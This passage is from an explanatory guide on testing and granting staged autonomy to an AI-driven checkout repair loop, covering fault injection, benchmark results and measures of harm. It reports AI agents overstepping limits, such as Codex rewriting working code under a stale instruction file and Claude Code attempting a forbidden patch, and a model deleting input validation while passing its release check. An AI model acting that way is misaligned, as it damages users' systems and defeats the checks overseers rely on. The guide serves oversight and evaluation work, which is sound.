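Real runs fall between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per situation and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per situation and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is 5.3 percent. If every trial passes, the results don't vary, so the team has to estimate ρ from something that does, such as whether the model made any edit.

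A model's repeated attempts at the same bug can be strongly correlated. In *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), four models attempted 50 real bugs five times each, and for most bugs a model's five attempts either all passed the tests or all failed. GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch on all five attempts for 19 of the bugs. Its wrong patches for the same bug were far more alike than patches for different bugs, so it apparently repeated the same misunderstanding.

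It is therefore better to run 300 different situations once each than 30 situations ten times. Some correlation still remains, because a model's mistake about how the shop handles vouchers will affect every voucher trial. In their tests of outdated observations, Zheng and colleagues had 3,456 proposed actions from only 16 kinds of operation. To allow for the correlation, they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole kinds of operation instead of single proposals.

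### Injecting faults into the loop

A loop also needs testing with bad information. A good model for this is a study of Rainbow, a framework for self-managing systems that predates language models. Rainbow receives measurements from small programs called probes, uses them to update an internal model of the system, and chooses among prepared strategies. Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness Evaluation of the Rainbow Framework for Self-Adaptation*, tested it on a demonstration news site and on industrial software that collects readings from devices such as solar panels. Each test worked as follows:

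1. They ran a realistic workload until Rainbow reached the analysis, planning or execution stage.
2. They corrupted the messages from one probe according to one rule, for example by emptying the message, removing its timestamp or replacing the value with −1.
3. They kept applying the same corruption for as long as that stage normally lasts.
4. They let Rainbow finish, then classified any failure on a scale that included a crash of the whole controller, a hang, and a silent failure, in which the controller carries on without acknowledging an error.

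They tested the stages separately because the same bad message can have different effects at different stages. A null message during analysis put an empty value into Rainbow's internal model, but one during planning or execution left the last valid value in place.

Problems appeared in 108 of 209 tests on the news site and 160 of 295 on the industrial software. Rainbow never crashed completely or hung, so a team that tested only for crashes would have concluded that it was robust. Over 90 percent of the failures were silent. For example, Rainbow accepted negative response times, and it checked that a message had a timestamp but not whether the date made sense.

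Separate teams had adapted Rainbow to the two systems, yet the failures followed similar patterns. Cámara and colleagues attribute the similarity to the single component that handles all incoming readings. They tested only one framework, but such a component seems a good place for a repair loop to check the range and age of every measurement.

For the checkout loop, a first set of faults might look like this:

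| Part of the loop | Injected fault | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Every reading arrives 20 minutes late | Wait for a reading from after the release |
| Error rate | The reading freezes | Detect the old timestamp and stop releasing |
| Logs | The last ten minutes are missing | Report the gap instead of assuming that there were no errors |
| Rollback | The command reports success, but the new version keeps running | Compare the running version with the saved one and page a person |
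| Supervisor | It crashes during a repair | Release nothing after the current permission expires |

As with Rainbow, the effect depends on when the reported error rate freezes. If it freezes at 0.2 percent before the voucher fault begins, the loop never starts, but if it freezes at 4 percent just after a correct patch, the loop keeps patching a checkout that already works.

Every fault also needs a harmless counterpart, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. For example, logs could be missing from a service unrelated to the checkout. Without such cases, a loop that stops at every irregularity would pass all the tests and never repair anything.

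The loop's written knowledge can also be wrong. Many software projects keep an instruction file for coding agents, which can fall out of date as the code changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), an outdated file led OpenAI's Codex to rewrite working code in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, and adding one sentence prevented all of Codex's rewrites. The 20 runs came from only 12 of the 40 projects. If each project had two runs, Codex made the mistake both times in eight projects, compared with the two or three expected if the runs were independent.

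### Measures for a repair loop

Once the loop is working, its owner needs a record that shows more than the number of closed incidents. Villegas, Müller and colleagues (2011), in *A Framework for Evaluating Quality-Driven Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, analysed over 20 approaches to self-managing software and found that their designers rarely stated which properties the adaptation should have. The framework lists nine properties of the controller, most of them adapted from control theory, and keeps them separate from properties of the managed system, such as availability. Six of the nine translate into measures for a repair loop as follows:

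| Controller property | Measure for a repair loop |
|---|---|
| Settling time | Time from the first alert until no further repair is needed |
| Overshoot | Harm at the worst point, such as the highest share of failed or mispriced orders |
| Stability | Share of faults that return within 30 days, and share of repairs that somebody reverts |
| Accuracy | Error rate after the last repair, compared with the target |
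| Termination | Repairs per incident, and share of incidents that end in a repair or a call to a person |
| Robustness | Share of injected faults that cause a silent failure |

The separation matters because a bad controller can produce good figures for the system. One of the approaches in the survey measures availability as

A = MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to recovery. If the checkout fails after 720 hours on average and engineers take an hour to restore it, availability is 99.86 percent. Suppose a loop restores it in half an hour, but its patches cause so many new faults that the checkout now fails every 360 hours. Availability is still 99.86 percent, although customers face twice as many outages. The share of repairs reverted and the share of faults that return would reveal the problem.

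Harm at the worst point matters for a similar reason. Suppose 4 percent of orders fail for 20 minutes, a bad patch raises this to 10 percent for the next 20, and a second patch then fixes the fault. The record shows a repair in 40 minutes. But at 3,000 orders an hour, 140 orders failed in that time, compared with 80 if the loop had done nothing. The fix needs about another half hour to prevent as many failures as the bad patch added.

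### SRE-Marathon: sixty faults in an hour

One of the best ideas in *SRE-Marathon* is to compare a loop with taking no action at all. Tian and colleagues also wanted to see what tests of single incidents, such as those in SREGym, leave out. Each run introduces about 60 faults into a live demonstration application over an hour, followed by another half hour of observation. On average, about six faults are active at once. Some of the faults are code changes that passed the service's own tests. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has fixed it.

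For each fault, the agent gets a third of the points for linking an alert to the right incident, a third for naming the correct service and cause, and a third for repairing the fault in time. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods on three applications. They ran nine of the methods with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts by fixed rules and calls the model once per cycle. A runbook that used no language model and matched each type of alert to an action came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults.

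The benchmark's design partly explains that repair rate. When agents did repair faults, the median time was about 7 to 13 minutes, so the benchmark removed many faults before a repair could take effect. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late.

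The number of faults in a run also seems to matter. ReAct, a simple agent, repaired 50 percent of faults in runs with five faults, 18 percent in runs with ten and 0.6 percent in the full runs. Its ability to group alerts hardly changed. The short runs also left faults in place until the end, which gave the agent more time to repair them, so the number of faults does not explain the whole drop. In the full runs, agents usually acted on the right service but applied the wrong remedy. ReAct aimed 44 of its 46 actions at faults it never repaired.

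Tian and colleagues also measured how much traffic failed or was slow in each run, as a percentage of the level in a run where nobody acted. Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model did worse than no action, and the worst reached 150.5 percent. These figures are imprecise. ORBIT never took any action, yet it scored 92.8 percent with one model and 98.6 with the other, rather than 100. OpsMem scored 124.3 percent after only five actions in three runs, so either those actions were very harmful or the measure varies a great deal between runs. A team that uses this comparison should repeat the no-action run several times.

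Median times can mislead too. With Kimi K2.5, one method took a median of 200 seconds to detect faults but only 68 to locate them, because each median covered only the faults that had reached that stage. A team's record should include the incidents its loop never resolved, because leaving them out makes the loop look faster when it fails on hard cases.

### Code after many changes

An hour of incidents is too short to show what happens to code that a model edits for months. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent received a new specification and had to extend its own earlier code without seeing the hidden tests or its previous conversation. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints, or 28.1 percent if tests carried over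 from earlier checkpoints are excluded. So at almost half of the checkpoints where its new work passed all its own tests, the program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far complexity builds up in a few functions, which they call structural erosion. They gave each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. If the rest of the program is ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each, their combined mass is also 120, so erosion is 50 percent.

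Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs and in 53 percent of 473 human-written repositories. Its average level was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the repositories. The comparison is loose, because the agents were adding whole features to small new programs. Telling the agents to avoid bad habits made their code cleaner at the start but in most cases didn't stop the decline, and it didn't increase the number of checkpoints they passed. A repair loop makes smaller changes, so its code would probably erode more slowly, but a loop that keeps adding special cases for vouchers to one pricing function follows the same pattern.

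Security can decline in a similar way. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure C and Java programs ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 versions. They report 37.6 percent more critical flaws after five rounds. The original programs had no known flaws, so the baseline for that percentage must be an early round of revision. The average number of flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Requests for new features led to 158 flaws in total, and requests for better security still led to 38. In one case, the model made a memory function faster by removing the check that kept data within bounds.

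GPT-4o is old, and the experiment had no release checks or human review. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with three newer models and 288 series of ten revisions. According to a static analyser, 4.2 to 10.5 percent of the series, depending on the model, ended with more serious flaws than they began with. The decline therefore seems smaller in newer models, but it has not disappeared.

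They then used the analyser as a release check for one of the models. It blocked every flaw it could recognise, but the share of series with hidden security problems, as judged by a separate model, rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent (12 and 20 of 96 series). The rise could be chance, but the check clearly did not prevent the hidden problems. In one example, the model simplified a program by deleting the function that validated users' input, and the analyser had no rule that caught the deletion. The team therefore has to judge long-term security with something other than the loop's own release checks.

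A shop can test for this decline by giving the loop 20 faults in succession on one copy of the checkout and keeping every patch it releases. After each patch, the team runs all the earlier tests and measures erosion. At the end, a person reviews the final code for security. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three consecutive revisions by a model before a person reviews the code, which is a sensible limit until the shop has its own results.

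### From read-only to autonomous repair

The loop can then gain authority in stages. *SRE-Marathon* separates read tools, reporting tools, a restart tool, and guarded tools that require the agent to name an incident it has reported. Permissions for a live loop can be divided in a similar way.

| Stage | What the loop may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Investigate alerts and record the repair it would make | Injected faults in its measurements cause no silent failures |
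| Drafting | Propose repairs for a person to approve | Its diagnosis was right in 11 of 11 incidents, or 17 of 18 |
| Reversible actions | Return to an earlier release or setting without approval | No harmful edit in 300 varied healthy trials, a safe response to every failed rollback, and 11 successes in 11 approved actions |
| Limited patches | Release patches for one kind of fault to 1 percent of orders | 29 successes in 29 approved patches of that kind, none reverted within 30 days, and no decline over 20 successive repairs |
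| Wider patches | Extend those patches to all orders in steps | Less total harm than in comparable periods when people made the repairs |

The required numbers of successes come from the earlier rule for acting. If a wrong repair does three times as much damage as a correct one prevents, the probability of success must be above 0.75. A loop at exactly 0.75 would succeed eleven times in a row only 4 percent of the time, so eleven straight successes are good evidence that it does better. For a threshold of 0.9, similar evidence requires 29 straight successes.

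The team has to choose the number of incidents in advance, because a loop that succeeds only 70 percent of the time will eventually produce eleven successes in a row, after about 165 incidents on average. If a healthy trial reveals a harmful edit and an engineer changes the prompt to prevent it, the team also needs new trials, because the engineer used the old ones to shape the prompt.

A team with 40 incidents a year needs more than three months to collect eleven and almost nine months to collect 29. If only one kind of fault counts, collecting 29 could take many years. Many small teams will therefore never have enough evidence to let a loop release source patches on its own, and it is sensible for them to stop at drafting. If a repair does harm at any stage, the team should return the loop to drafting until they have found the reason.

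The loop should also return to drafting when its model changes, because its record comes from the old model. In *SRE-Marathon*, five methods did worse than no action with Kimi K2.5 but better than no action with GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct showed the reverse, though it was only slightly worse than no action with Luna. Some of this is probably noise, but a team cannot assume that a stronger model will be safer in its loop. Before letting the new model act on the live system, the team should repeat the healthy trials, the injected faults and the 20 successive repairs. It should also repeat them after changing the prompt or tools, since a single sentence in the prompt was enough to stop Codex from rewriting working code.

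Models can also change without an announcement. Mehta notes that a hosted model may drift and that providers supply no permanent fingerprint to check it against. The team can watch for this by running the same 50 healthy trials every night. If the loop normally makes a needless edit in 10 percent of them, it will make about five a night, and chance would produce twelve or more only about once a year. Twelve or more in one night is therefore enough reason to suspend the loop's permission to release until someone investigates.
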